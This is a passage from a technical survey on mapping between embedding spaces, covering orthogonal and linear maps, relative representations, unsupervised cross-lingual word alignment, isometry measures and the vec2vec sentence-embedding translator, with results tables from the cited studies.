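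| Dimensions (English, Spanish) | Free linear map | Unit vectors and orthogonal map |
|---|---|---|
| 300, 300 | 30.4% | 39.0% |
| 500, 500 | 25.8% | 39.9% |
| 700, 700 | 20.7% | 41.0% |
| 800, 200 | 35.4% | 40.1% |

With equal widths, the free map gets worse as the vectors get wider. This looks like overfitting, since a 700-dimensional map has 490,000 adjustable numbers and was fitted on only 5,400 pairs. The orthogonal map doesn't get worse. However, Xing and colleagues changed both the vector training and the type of map, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed. For the unequal widths, they padded the shorter vectors with a small constant and rescaled them, a solution they call ad hoc.

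A comparison on ready-made vectors suggests that the constraint on the map accounts for only part of the gain. In *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017) fitted maps on a 5,000-word dictionary, then used them to translate 1,500 common and rare English words into Italian. The unconstrained linear map was right 33.8% of the time and the Procrustes solution 36.9%. The gain was larger for Italian to English, where accuracy rose from 24.9% to 32.2%.

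Smith and colleagues raised English–Italian translation accuracy to 43.1%, mostly through a better way of choosing the translation. Some words, called hubs, are the nearest neighbour of many mapped vectors, so a nearest-neighbour search often picks them wrongly. Smith and colleagues used an "inverted softmax", which penalises candidates that are close to many source words. Word frequency made a much bigger difference than any of these improvements, with accuracy of 69% for the most common words and 20% for the rarest.

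Smith and colleagues also give a proof that the map should be orthogonal. Suppose W maps English vectors to Italian and Q maps Italian vectors to English. The similarity between an English word and an Italian one should be the same in both spaces, which makes Q the transpose of W. A word mapped to Italian and back should also return to where it started, so WᵀW is the identity, which means W is orthogonal. The argument depends heavily on the premise that similarities match in the two spaces. If the Italian vectors were a stretched copy of the English ones, a stretching map would translate every word perfectly, even though similarities would differ between the spaces. The proof therefore shows what kind of map treats both languages alike, but not that such a map relates the two languages.

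Orthogonal maps may also cope better with a bad dictionary. Smith and colleagues replaced their dictionary with the 47,074 strings that appear in both languages' vocabularies, such as "DNA" and "Tortilla". Many of these matches are presumably wrong, since the same spelling can have different meanings. Their full method still reached 40%, while the free linear map fell to 1%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of orthogonality, because their method also corrected for hubs. But a free linear map with a different hub correction reached only 6%, so the orthogonality constraint probably accounts for most of the difference. Canonical correlation analysis, which stretches both spaces before rotating them, reached 29%, which suggests that a method can tolerate a bad dictionary without being strictly orthogonal. Later researchers matched languages without any dictionary.

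The same approach works for whole sentences, at least crudely. Smith and colleagues represented each sentence by adding up its word vectors and rescaling the sum to length 1, which ignores word order. After fitting the map on 300,000 translated sentences from the European Parliament, they found the Italian translation of an English sentence among 200,000 candidates 68% of the time.

### Describing points by their anchors

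Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues found a way to compare spaces without fitting a map. Choose a set of paired examples as anchors, and describe every other input by its cosine similarities to them. The result is a relative representation. If x is an input's vector and the rows of A are the anchors' vectors, all rescaled to length 1, the description is xAᵀ. Rotating the whole space replaces x with xR and A with AR, and the description becomes

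(xR)(AR)ᵀ = xRRᵀAᵀ = xAᵀ

which is the same as before. In the quarter-turn example, with A and B as anchors, sentence C has cosine similarities of −1 and 0 in both networks, although its coordinates are (−2,0) in one and (0,−2) in the other. Uniform scaling makes no difference either. The widths of the two spaces don't matter because the description has one entry per anchor.

A stretch or a shift changes the cosines. Using too few anchors also loses information. With A as the only anchor, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both get the description 0.6, so we can't distinguish a point from its mirror image. A classifier trained on ordinary vectors must also be retrained before it can use relative representations.

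### Translating between trained encoders

To avoid the retraining, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, returned to fitted maps. They took six pretrained image encoders and seven pretrained text encoders, and fitted a linear classifier to each encoder's vectors on several datasets. They then gave each classifier vectors from a different encoder of the same kind, translated by a map fitted on about as many anchors as the vectors had dimensions. The table gives the average accuracy over the combinations of encoder and classifier.

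| Dataset | Own encoder | No map | Relative | Linear | Affine | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| TREC (types of question) | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
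| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The orthogonal map keeps most of the accuracy of the original combination and does about as well as the affine map, which is less constrained. Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the relation between these encoders is mostly orthogonal. The linear map scores low even though it has more freedom than the orthogonal one. They computed it by exact least squares, which can fit almost all the noise with so few anchors. They fitted the affine map by many small adjustments, which often overfits less.

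They also replaced each linear map with the nearest orthogonal one and report that accuracy rose or fell only slightly, but on TREC it fell from 0.74 to 0.57.

Although the fitted map is orthogonal, the whole procedure doesn't preserve the original distances. Before fitting, Maiorca and colleagues rescaled every coordinate in both spaces to have mean 0 and variance 1, which stretches each coordinate by its own factor. When they only rescaled each vector to length 1, the orthogonal map's accuracy was slightly lower on most datasets (0.68 on the 100 classes of photographs and 0.60 on DBpedia), so the per-coordinate rescaling helped but wasn't essential.

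They also translated between text and images, using news articles and their accompanying pictures. With 2,000 anchors and an orthogonal map, some classifiers trained on pictures did better on translated text than on pictures. The map can't have added information about the news, so presumably the text encoders captured more of an article's topic than the image encoders did, and the map preserved enough of that for the classifiers to use.

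Results were less clear-cut for autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct their input. Maiorca and colleagues trained the same architecture twice with different random seeds and translated between the two 500-dimensional spaces using 1,000 anchors. Across four image datasets, the average cosine similarity between translated and true vectors was 0.90 to 0.94 with an orthogonal map and 0.94 to 0.96 with an affine one. Maiorca and colleagues infer that the spaces differ by more than a rotation. The gap between the two maps is consistent with that, but it is small, and the reconstructed images were almost equally accurate with either map.

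### Agreement created by the fit

As with the 100 texts earlier, a free linear map can fit arbitrary pairs perfectly. If we use only A and B from the quarter-turn example and swap their partners by mistake, (1,0) is paired with (−2,0) and (0,2) with (0,1). The linear map that sends (x, y) to (−2x, y/2) fits these pairs perfectly. The best orthogonal map leaves a squared error of 2, so the mistake is visible.

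In high dimensions, even an orthogonal map can closely fit randomly matched pairs. Random unit vectors in 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so the distances between them are all close to √2. If we pair 100 of them with another 100 at random, the best orthogonal map gives an average cosine similarity above 0.95 between the mapped vectors and their partners. Real embeddings spread out less evenly, which weakens the effect, but a close fit is poor evidence that the two spaces correspond when there are fewer pairs than dimensions.

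The obvious check is to test the map on held-out pairs, which were not used to fit it. In the random example, the map would do no better than chance on a 101st pair. The held-out pairs also have to be independent of the fitting pairs. If one X-ray of a patient is used for fitting and another for testing, the test partly measures memorization.

It also helps to shuffle the pairs so that the partners no longer match, fit the same kind of map on them, and test it the same way. The resulting score shows how well the procedure can do without any true correspondence. If all the target vectors point in roughly the same direction, as E5's seem to, the shuffled map will also achieve a high cosine similarity. These checks matter even more for a neural network that translates between spaces, since it may have millions of adjustable weights. To find out whether a relation preserves distances, we also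 need to compare an orthogonal map with a less constrained one on the same held-out pairs.

### Matching X-rays to reports

In *DuoJEPA*, Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues (2026) ran all of these checks on chest X-rays and their radiology reports. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on about 183,000 pairs. Each encoder learned partly from its own kind of data and had an extra layer that translated its vectors into the other encoder's space. The training objective favored translated vectors that were closer to their true partners than to other candidates. Training did not directly push the two spaces into the same coordinates, and without translation an X-ray's vector was no closer to its own report's vector than to any other report's.

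They then fitted a single scaled orthogonal map between the two spaces, without the translation layers, using 1,859 pairs from patients outside the training data. They tested the map on 202 further pairs by checking whether the correct partner was among the ten nearest of the 202 candidates. They did the same for optical and radar satellite images of the same places, with 8,000 pairs for fitting and 4,000 candidates.

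| Map | X-ray to report | Report to X-ray | Optical to radar | Radar to optical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 4.0% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Scaled rotation, shuffled pairs | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.30% | 0.28% |
| Scaled rotation, true pairs | 77.2% | 79.7% | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| Free linear map | 74.8% | 77.7% | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| Trained translation layer | 78.7% | 78.7% | 77.3% | 79.2% |

Chance is about 5% for the X-rays and 0.25% for the satellite images, so the shuffled maps learned nothing useful. The free linear map does hardly any better than the rotation, and for the X-rays slightly worse. Most of the linear relation between the spaces is therefore a rotation. (It could equally be a reflection. The vectors have no variation along one direction, so one singular value is zero, and the choice between the two remains open in the way described above.)

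Finding a partner among the top ten of 202 doesn't require a very accurate map. The fitted scales for the X-rays and reports were 0.60 in one direction and 0.62 in the other. If Gokmen and colleagues chose them by least squares, as is usual, the product of the two scales is the share of the variation in the vectors that the rotation accounts for, which is only about 37%. That figure comes from the pairs used for fitting, where some agreement is due to chance. For the satellite images, the equivalent figure is about 63%.

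In the most important control, Gokmen and colleagues retrained the optical and radar encoders separately, without a translation objective, and then fitted the same maps.

| Training (20,000 steps) | Map | Optical to radar | Radar to optical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | Scaled rotation | 70.4% | 69.5% |
| Separately | Scaled rotation | 7.1% | 11.4% |
| Separately | Free linear map | 31.7% | 27.8% |

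The separately trained encoders share some structure, since even 7% is far above chance, but a rotation captures little of it and a map that can stretch captures much more. Rescaling each coordinate first, as Maiorca and colleagues did, raises the rotation's scores only to 17.6% and 20.6%. Gokmen and colleagues conclude that joint training produced the near-rotation rather than revealing an existing one. The comparison relies on a single run of separate training, which also differed from the joint run in another training setting, so the exact size of the gap may not hold up.

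Two differences may explain why orthogonal maps succeeded between Maiorca and colleagues' encoders, which were also trained separately. Their main comparison paired encoders for the same type of data, either images or text, whereas optical and radar sensors measure different properties of the ground. They also tested the maps on classification, which is easier than retrieval because a translated vector only has to fall in the right category, not near one particular item.

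## Word vectors matched across languages without a dictionary

The three-point example showed that points can be identified from their distances alone. Word translation was the first large test of this idea on real data. Researchers took word vectors trained separately on text in two languages, such as English and Italian, and looked for a map between the two sets without using any known translations.

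Matching word vectors without a dictionary is obsolete as a practical translation tool because translation software now uses models that handle whole sentences. It is still the best-studied case of matching without known pairs failing.

### A game between a map and a discriminator

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, used vectors of 300 numbers that a program called fastText had learned from each language's Wikipedia. They wanted a matrix W that turns English vectors into, for example, Spanish ones. If W is right, the mapped English vectors should be distributed just like the Spanish vectors. To test this, they trained a second neural network, the discriminator, to tell mapped English vectors from Spanish ones.

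The discriminator receives one vector v at a time and outputs P(v), the probability that v is a mapped English vector. Training alternates between two steps:

- Adjust the discriminator to make −log P(Wx) − log(1 − P(y)) smaller, averaged over English words x and Spanish words y. This rewards correct answers.
- Adjust W to make −log(1 − P(Wx)) smaller. This rewards W for fooling the discriminator.

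Researchers call this adversarial training. Conneau and colleagues showed the discriminator only the 50,000 most frequent words, because rare words have less reliable vectors.

They also kept W close to an orthogonal map, which made training more stable. After each step they replaced W with

(1 + β)W − β(WWᵀ)W

where β is 0.01. This changes each singular value s of W to s + βs(1 − s²). A singular value of 1 stays put, while 1.2 falls to about 1.195 and 0.8 rises to about 0.803, so W drifts back towards an orthogonal map whenever training pulls it away.

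The discriminator never compares a word with its translation, so W can fool it and still translate badly. Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, showed this on artificial data with two large clusters and some smaller ones inside them. Adversarial matching always lined up the large clusters but got the small ones right only half the time. They found similar mistakes in a map from English to Russian, which sent "aunt" to the word for "grandmother", "Uruguay" to "Argentina" and "comedian" to "actor".

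Conneau and colleagues added a refinement step. They took the most frequent words and kept only mutual nearest neighbours, meaning pairs in which each word is the other's closest match. They treated these pairs as a dictionary and solved the Procrustes problem on them. The new map gives a better dictionary, so one can repeat the step, but further rounds usually improved translation accuracy by less than one percentage point.

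Without a dictionary, they also needed another way to decide when to stop training. They translated 10,000 frequent words with the current map and computed the average cosine similarity between the mapped words and their supposed translations. This average tracked the true accuracy well.

### Hub words

Hubs, words that are nearest neighbours of many mapped vectors, are a bigger problem here than for maps fitted on a dictionary. They cause errors in the final translations and also put wrong pairs into the dictionary used for refinement.

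The correction that Conneau and colleagues proposed compares each similarity with what is normal for the two words involved:

CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

Here r(y) is the average cosine similarity between y and its ten nearest mapped source words, and r(Wx) is the same thing for Wx and its ten nearest target words. (CSLS stands for cross-domain similarity local scaling.) Suppose a mapped English word has a similarity of 0.70 with a hub and 0.65 with its true translation. Ordinary nearest-neighbour search picks the hub. But if r is 0.65 for the hub and 0.50 for the translation, the hub scores 1.40 − 0.65 = 0.75 and the translation 1.30 − 0.50 = 0.80. (We can ignore r(Wx), which is the same for both.)

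The table shows how often the first guess was right for 1,500 English words, with 200,000 candidates in each target language.

| Method | Spanish | French | German | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial map | 69.8% | 70.4% | 63.1% | 29.1% | 18.5% |
| With hub correction | 75.7% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 37.2% | 23.4% |
| With hub correction and refinement | 81.7% | 82.3% | 74.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |
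| Procrustes on a 5,000-word dictionary, with hub correction | 81.4% | 81.1% | 73.5% | 51.7% | 42.7% |

For Spanish, French and German, the map learned without word pairs was slightly better than the one fitted on a dictionary. Conneau and colleagues point out that refinement can use more than 5,000 words. For Russian and Chinese, the map learned without pairs was clearly worse, and even the one fitted on a dictionary got more than 40% of the words wrong.

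Accuracy depended heavily on the training text. From English to Italian, it was 66% with vectors from Wikipedia but 45% with vectors from general web pages. The two sets of vectors also came from different training algorithms, but Conneau and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the text. They found a similar effect within English. Their method perfectly aligned two sets of English vectors trained on the same text from different random starts, but it was less accurate when one set came from Wikipedia and the other from newswire, especially for rare words.

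### Starting from sorted similarities

*A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2018) does not use the discriminator. Every word has a list of similarities to all the other words in its own language. We can't compare an English list with an Italian one directly, because we don't know which entries correspond. But we can compare them after sorting each from largest to smallest, because in two isometric spaces a word and its translation have identical sorted lists.

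We identified A in the three-point example the same way, because it was the only point whose distances to the others were √5 and 3. In both cases, the method fails when two points have the same list of distances.

Artetxe and colleagues computed such lists for the 4,000 most frequent words of each language and paired up words with similar lists. (They first took the square root of the similarity matrix, which worked better.) For English and Italian, only 0.52% of the resulting dictionary was correct, but that was enough to start a process called self-learning, which repeats two steps:

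1. Fit the best orthogonal maps to the current dictionary.
2. Use the mapped vectors to build a new dictionary.

A slightly better map yields a slightly better dictionary, which in turn helps produce a better map. But a bad dictionary may produce a map that just reproduces it. To avoid getting stuck this way, Artetxe and colleagues randomly ignored 90% of the similarities between the two languages when building each new dictionary, and ignored fewer whenever progress stalled. They also built the dictionary in both directions and applied the hub correction.

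Two of these ingredients were indispensable. Average accuracy from English to Italian was 48%, but it fell to zero without the hub correction and to almost zero with a random starting dictionary. A final step stretched both spaces, so the finished map did not preserve distances exactly. Accuracy was still 46% without this step.

They ran their method and Conneau and colleagues' code ten times each on word vectors trained on web pages and news, a harder test than vectors trained on Wikipedia. They counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 5%.

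| Languages | Self-learning, average | Adversarial, average | Adversarial, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 48.2% | 42.2% | 9 of 10 |
| English–Spanish | 37.3% | 21.2% | 6 of 10 |
| English–Italian | 48.1% | 13.6% | 3 of 10 |
| English–Finnish | 32.6% | 0.4% | 0 of 10 |

Self-learning succeeded in every run. Its score for Finnish almost equals the 32.9% of the best earlier method trained on a 5,000-word dictionary.

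However, it scored 0% in both directions when Patra and colleagues tried it on the Wikipedia vectors for English and Chinese, while the adversarial method scored over 30%. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) report in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* that methods of this kind still scored 0% on many distant language pairs, such as English and Japanese. They blame the starting dictionary, which fell below the minimum quality that self-learning needs.

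### The Gromov-Wasserstein objective

Sorting the similarities discards which other word each one belongs to. A method that keeps this information has to match all the words at once. Optimal transport, a standard tool for matching two sets of points, moves one set onto the other while minimizing a total penalty based on how far each point moves. But the distance between an English point and a Spanish one is meaningless while one space is rotated relative to the other.

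Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, got round this by comparing distances within one language to distances within the other. Let C_ik be the distance between words i and k in the first language, and D_jl the distance between words j and l in the second. Let Γ_ij be the weight on matching i with j. The aim is to find the matching Γ that minimises

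Σ ½(C_ik − D_jl)² Γ_ij Γ_kl

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. Matching i with j and k with l is therefore expensive if i and k are close together while j and l are far apart. The weights can't be negative, and they have to add up to the same total for every word in a language, so no word can take more than its share of the matches. This also makes hubs less of a problem.

In the quarter-turn example, each of the three points has a total weight of 1/3. The correct matching has a cost of 0, because it pairs every distance with an equal one. Swapping A and C pairs √5 with √8 and √8 with √5, which gives a cost of about 0.08.

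Exact search is impractical with thousands of words, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola improved the matching Γ step by step, solving an ordinary optimal transport problem at each step. This method may find only a local optimum. Memory limited them to 20,000 words per language, so they extended the result to the remaining words by solving a Procrustes problem on the matched ones. They used cosine similarities instead of distances because they gave better results.

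On Conneau and colleagues' Wikipedia vectors, the method correctly translated 81.7% of words from English to Spanish, 81.3% to French, 71.9% to German and 45.1% to Russian. These figures are close to those for the refined adversarial map, and the method took 37 minutes per language pair, compared with 957 for the adversarial method on the same computer. But the Russian result depended heavily on the strength of a smoothing term, which spreads each word's weight over several matches. Making that term ten times stronger cut accuracy to 26.1%. On the harder Finnish vectors that Artetxe and colleagues used, the method scored only 6.8%, or 18.3% after rescaling the similarities in both languages to the same range.

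The minimum cost can also serve as a distance between languages. For the 2,000 most frequent words, Chinese was the farthest from the other languages, and the Romance languages were close together. English was about as far from German as from French, even though it is a Germanic language. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suspect that other aspects of the data, such as the amount of text, influenced these distances.

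*Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* (2018) searches for the orthogonal map and the word matching at the same time, and reports significantly better results than adversarial training. By 2018, several quite different methods could translate between English and Spanish using only the geometry of the word vectors.

### New languages, texts and algorithms

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested the adversarial method under less favourable conditions. For comparison, they fitted a map on a crude dictionary of words spelled the same in both languages. The last column of the table shows how much the two languages' nearest-neighbour graphs differ, by a measure explained below.

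| Languages | Pair-free | Same spelling | Graph difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% | 6.61 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% | 7.33 |

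For the languages in the bottom three rows, a crude dictionary was enough to find a map that translated 28% to 43% of the words correctly, so a useful map existed, but the adversarial game failed to find it. With different random seeds, roughly one run in ten found a map for these languages about as good as the one for Turkish.

Accuracy for Finnish stayed at 0% even with vectors trained on a larger text of 1.7 billion words. Shortening the vectors from 300 numbers per word to 40 raised accuracy to 15% for Finnish, 14% for Estonian and 24% for Greek, but lowered it to 50% for Spanish. Søgaard and colleagues suggest that longer vectors encode rare peculiarities of a language, which make matching harder.

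They next varied the subject matter, using parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents, with 1.1 million sentences from each. The pair-free method worked well for English and Spanish when both sets of vectors came from the same kind of text, but its accuracy was close to zero when they came from different kinds. It did poorly for Finnish and Hungarian in every combination.

Changing the training algorithm hurt accuracy just as much. FastText can learn vectors by predicting a word's neighbours from the word (skip-gram) or the word from its neighbours (CBOW). Accuracy was 82% with skip-gram vectors for both English and Spanish, but 0% when the Spanish vectors came from CBOW, even though these matched human judgements of word similarity about as well. Changing lesser settings, such as the number of neighbours, lowered accuracy by less than two points. Conneau and colleagues had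 successfully aligned skip-gram and CBOW vectors, but both sets were English. Perhaps the method works despite a change of language or a change of algorithm, but not both.

The graph measure in the table offers a partial explanation. For a sample of words, draw a line from each word to its nearest neighbour, and do the same for the translations. Every such graph has a Laplacian matrix, with each word's number of lines on the diagonal and −1 wherever a line joins two words. If the two graphs have the same pattern of lines, their Laplacians have the same eigenvalues. Søgaard and colleagues measured the difference as

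Δ = (λ₁ − μ₁)² + … + (λₖ − μₖ)²

where the λs and μs are the k largest eigenvalues of the two graphs, with k chosen to cover about 90% of their total. For example, three words in a chain have the eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0, and three words in a triangle have 3, 3 and 0, so Δ is 4.

Across the eight language pairs, the correlation between Δ and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.89. This is strong, but eight pairs are very few, and the calculation used only ten samples of ten words each. Computing Δ this way also requires translations, so it can't be done without a dictionary. Matching doesn't need perfect agreement, however. When Søgaard and colleagues compared ten samples of frequent English nouns with their Spanish translations, the two graphs were identical in only one sample, yet the map between these languages was right 82% of the time.

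### Measuring the departure from isometry

The graph measure depends only on which words are nearest neighbors. Patra and colleagues used the Gromov-Hausdorff distance, which depends on distances. Suppose we move one cloud of points by an isometry to fit the other as closely as possible. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance is then the largest distance from any point in either cloud to its nearest point in the other. It is zero if the two clouds have exactly the same shape.

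Computing exactly how much two languages' clouds of word vectors differ in shape is impractical, so researchers have used a lower bound. They took the 5,000 most frequent words of each language, joined every two words closer than a threshold t, then gradually increased t and recorded when clusters merged. Clouds of the same shape produce the same record, so a difference between the two records shows that the shapes differ. The bound is computed from that difference, and because it is only a lower bound, a small value doesn't prove that the shapes are the same.

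| English with | Gromov-Hausdorff bound | Pair-free adversarial map | Relaxed map with a dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.17 | 82.3% | 83.9% |
| Spanish | 0.20 | 81.7% | 84.3% |
| Ukrainian | 0.34 | 29.1% | 40.7% |
| Russian | 0.44 | 44.0% | 57.1% |
| Swedish | 0.46 | 53.3% | 65.1% |
| Greek | 0.47 | 37.9% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 0.50 | 34.6% | 38.1% |
| Korean | 0.92 | 5.1% | 39.9% |

Accuracy falls as the bound rises. For the pair-free map, the correlation has a strength of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for the graph measure on the same languages. Patra and colleagues conclude that isometry breaks down as languages become more distantly related. The table supports this only roughly. Swedish is Germanic, like English, but its bound is almost the same as Greek's. Greek scored 38% here but 0.1% in Søgaard and colleagues' experiments with the same method, which shows how erratic adversarial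 training can be.

The last column comes from a map that Patra and colleagues did not force to be orthogonal. Their training objective combined the adversarial game, a dictionary, and a reward for keeping WᵀWx close to x. An orthogonal W makes the two exactly equal, but training can move W away from orthogonality where stretching the space fits the dictionary better. A simpler version of this method scored 55.7% from English to Russian, against 51.7% for an orthogonal map fitted on the same dictionary. For Spanish the gain was only 0.9 points, as we might expect if the English and Spanish spaces are nearly isometric. The relaxed map was 4.7 points better from Chinese to English but 1.6 points worse from English to Chinese. The relaxed method also used the adversarial game and filtered out hubs, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of allowing stretches.

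A few known pairs made the search much more reliable. With 50 pairs, the relaxed method was right 82.1% of the time from English to Spanish and 32.6% from English to Chinese, while three other methods with the same pairs scored below 1%. The relaxed method's scores are hardly better than the adversarial method's without any pairs, so the 50 pairs mainly helped training reach a good map.

### Distant languages or too little text?

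Languages far from English often have small Wikipedias, so the effects of poorly trained word vectors could be mistaken for a real difference between languages. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, tried to separate the two and found a correlation of 0.72 between the size of a language's Wikipedia and the accuracy of the map from English.

They then tested the effect of limiting the text for Spanish, a language with plenty of it. They trained Spanish vectors on samples of between 10,000 and 15 million sentences and mapped English onto each set, using a dictionary so that a failed search could not affect the result. Accuracy for frequent words levelled off at one to two million sentences, but rarer words needed about ten million. Arabic and Japanese showed a similar pattern.

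The clearest result comes from mapping English to English, which rules out differences between languages as a cause. Vectors trained on a small sample still failed to map perfectly onto vectors trained on all of Wikipedia, so too little training is enough by itself to prevent isometry. Perfect accuracy required a million sentences for frequent words and five million for infrequent ones, which is more text than most small Wikipedias contain.

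It is harder to say whether it also explains the gap between particular languages. Vulić and colleagues compared Spanish with Basque, which is spoken in the same region but unrelated. They measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right translation comes first, ½ when it is second, and so on. They then equalised the amount of text, then the topics, and finally the word endings, by reducing every word to its dictionary form.

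| Text used | English–Spanish | English–Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Samples of equal size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| Same topics as well | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| Dictionary forms as well | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

The gap between Spanish and Basque shrinks by more than half, but mostly because Spanish gets worse. Basque never improves on its score with the full Wikipedia. With only 409,000 words of text, Spanish does as badly as Quechua, and both score below 0.1. These experiments show that we can bring Spanish down to the level of a language with little text, but not that more text would bring Basque or Quechua up to the level of Spanish.

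The results for Chinese are a reason to doubt that a shortage of text alone explains poor matches. Chinese has plenty of text, as Vulić and colleagues acknowledge, but even with a 5,000-word dictionary, Conneau and colleagues' map from English translated only 43% of words correctly, compared with 81% for Spanish. The gap may come from the languages themselves, from what their speakers write about, or from how software divides Chinese text into words, and none of these studies separates the three.

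### When the spaces nearly match

Across the studies, the vector spaces of related languages are often nearly isometric when the same algorithm is trained on plenty of text about similar subjects, and the match is best for frequent words. Changing the subject matter or shortening the training can destroy this near-isometry even within one language. The effect of linguistic distance is less certain, because most of the distant languages in these experiments also had less text.

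Failing to find a map without translation pairs is only weak evidence that two word-vector spaces don't match. For Greek, Estonian and Finnish, the adversarial method failed, but a crude dictionary was enough to produce useful maps. Held-out translation pairs are a better test of whether the spaces have similar geometry.

Ramidi and Scharp argue that when a method finds the correspondence without any outside help, the shared structure must already have been in the data. That seems right for English and Spanish, but some of that structure may come from the choice of text. Søgaard and colleagues describe Wikipedia as a "near-parallel corpus" because its editions cover many of the same subjects. Vectors trained on two editions may match partly because both editions have articles about the same cities, films and footballers.

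## Sentence and image encoders matched without paired examples

Most common English words have a Spanish translation, so nearly every point in one set of word vectors has a match in the other. Two collections of sentences rarely share a sentence, so a method for matching sentence embeddings has to use two clouds of points, similar only in overall shape, to learn a map that works for any text. In 2025, Jha and colleagues did this with vec2vec, a system that combines the adversarial training used in word translation with several other training objectives.

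### Adapters and a shared space

vec2vec consists of five small neural networks. Two input adapters, A₁ and A₂, turn the embeddings of encoder 1 and encoder 2 into vectors of a common width. A shared network T then processes these vectors in the same way whichever encoder they came from, and its output is the shared latent space. Two output adapters, B₁ and B₂, turn latent vectors back into embeddings for encoder 1 or encoder 2. Different chains of these networks do different jobs:

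- A₁, T, B₂ translates from encoder 1 to encoder 2. Call this F₁.
- A₂, T, B₁ translates from encoder 2 to encoder 1. Call this F₂.
- A₁, T, B₁ and A₂, T, B₂ take an embedding into the latent space and back to where it started.

The adapters can bend and stretch the space as well as rotate it, so their design doesn't require the two encoders' spaces to have the same shape. Only the training losses, which measure the errors that training tries to reduce, impose that requirement.

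The adversarial loss uses discriminators like those in word translation. Some are trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones. Others are applied to the latent vectors, which pushes those from the two encoders toward the same distribution. Otherwise, the two encoders might use separate regions of the latent space, and B₂ would have to translate latent vectors unlike those it was trained on. As with words, though, the discriminators can fail to detect translated embeddings even when every text is mapped to the wrong place.

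The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between an embedding and the result of mapping it into the latent space and back. It stops the adapters from discarding information when they map embeddings into that space.

The cycle-consistency loss is ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², the squared error after translating an embedding to the other encoder and back. It stops F₁ from merging different texts, since F₂ couldn't separate them again, but it allows consistent swaps. In the quarter-turn example, F₁ could send A to C's position and C to A's, and F₂ could swap them back. The translated cloud would look right, and every embedding would return to its starting point.

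The last loss, vector space preservation, deals with such swaps. It takes a batch of embeddings and penalises translations that change their dot products. Swapping A and C would double the length of A's vector and halve the length of C's, so the dot product of each with itself would change. A translation that kept every dot product would be an isometry on those points, so this loss pulls a flexible network towards preserving distances. (The formula that Jha and colleagues print compares the dot products of one collection with those of translations from the other. That makes little sense for unrelated texts, so presumably they meant to compare the same embeddings before and after translation.)

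Jha and colleagues found that retrieval from GTE to GTR fell from 91% to 0% when they removed any one of the distance-preservation loss, the cycle-consistency loss or the latent discriminators, or left the training settings untuned. This is weaker evidence that each part matters than it looks, because training often fails even with every part in place. Their tally of 25 fully trained models suggests that they ran each reduced version only once.

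### Accuracy on Wikipedia text

Jha and colleagues trained each translator by giving one encoder a million short passages and the other encoder a different million. All the passages came from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They then translated 65,536 more embeddings in batches of 8,192 and looked for each text's true vector within its batch.

Of the 20 translations between five text encoders, the six among GTE, E5 and Stella are not a real test, because these encoders share a BERT ancestor and their raw vectors already match. Translating from GTE to E5 made matching slightly worse, with the average rank of the right text going from 1.00 without translation to 5.19 with it.

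The other 14 translations connect encoders whose raw vectors match no better than chance. vec2vec put the right text first between 82% and 100% of the time, and its average rank was between 1.02 and 2.88. The cosine similarity between translated and true vectors was 0.74 to 0.87. (The paper's introduction mentions similarities of up to 0.96, but the highest in its results is 0.92, for two encoders with the BERT ancestor.)

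For comparison, Jha and colleagues tried four matching algorithms on an easier problem, in which both collections contained the same texts and only the pairing was missing. On the 14 translations that matter, the best algorithm almost never found the right text, and the right text's average rank was between about 2,660 and 3,890, compared with 4,096 for guessing. Three of the four compare vectors across the two spaces directly, which can't work unless the spaces already share coordinates. The fourth, Gromov-Wasserstein matching, doesn't have this problem, so its failure needs another explanation, which comes from the work on images and words.

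### Tweets, patient records and other encoders

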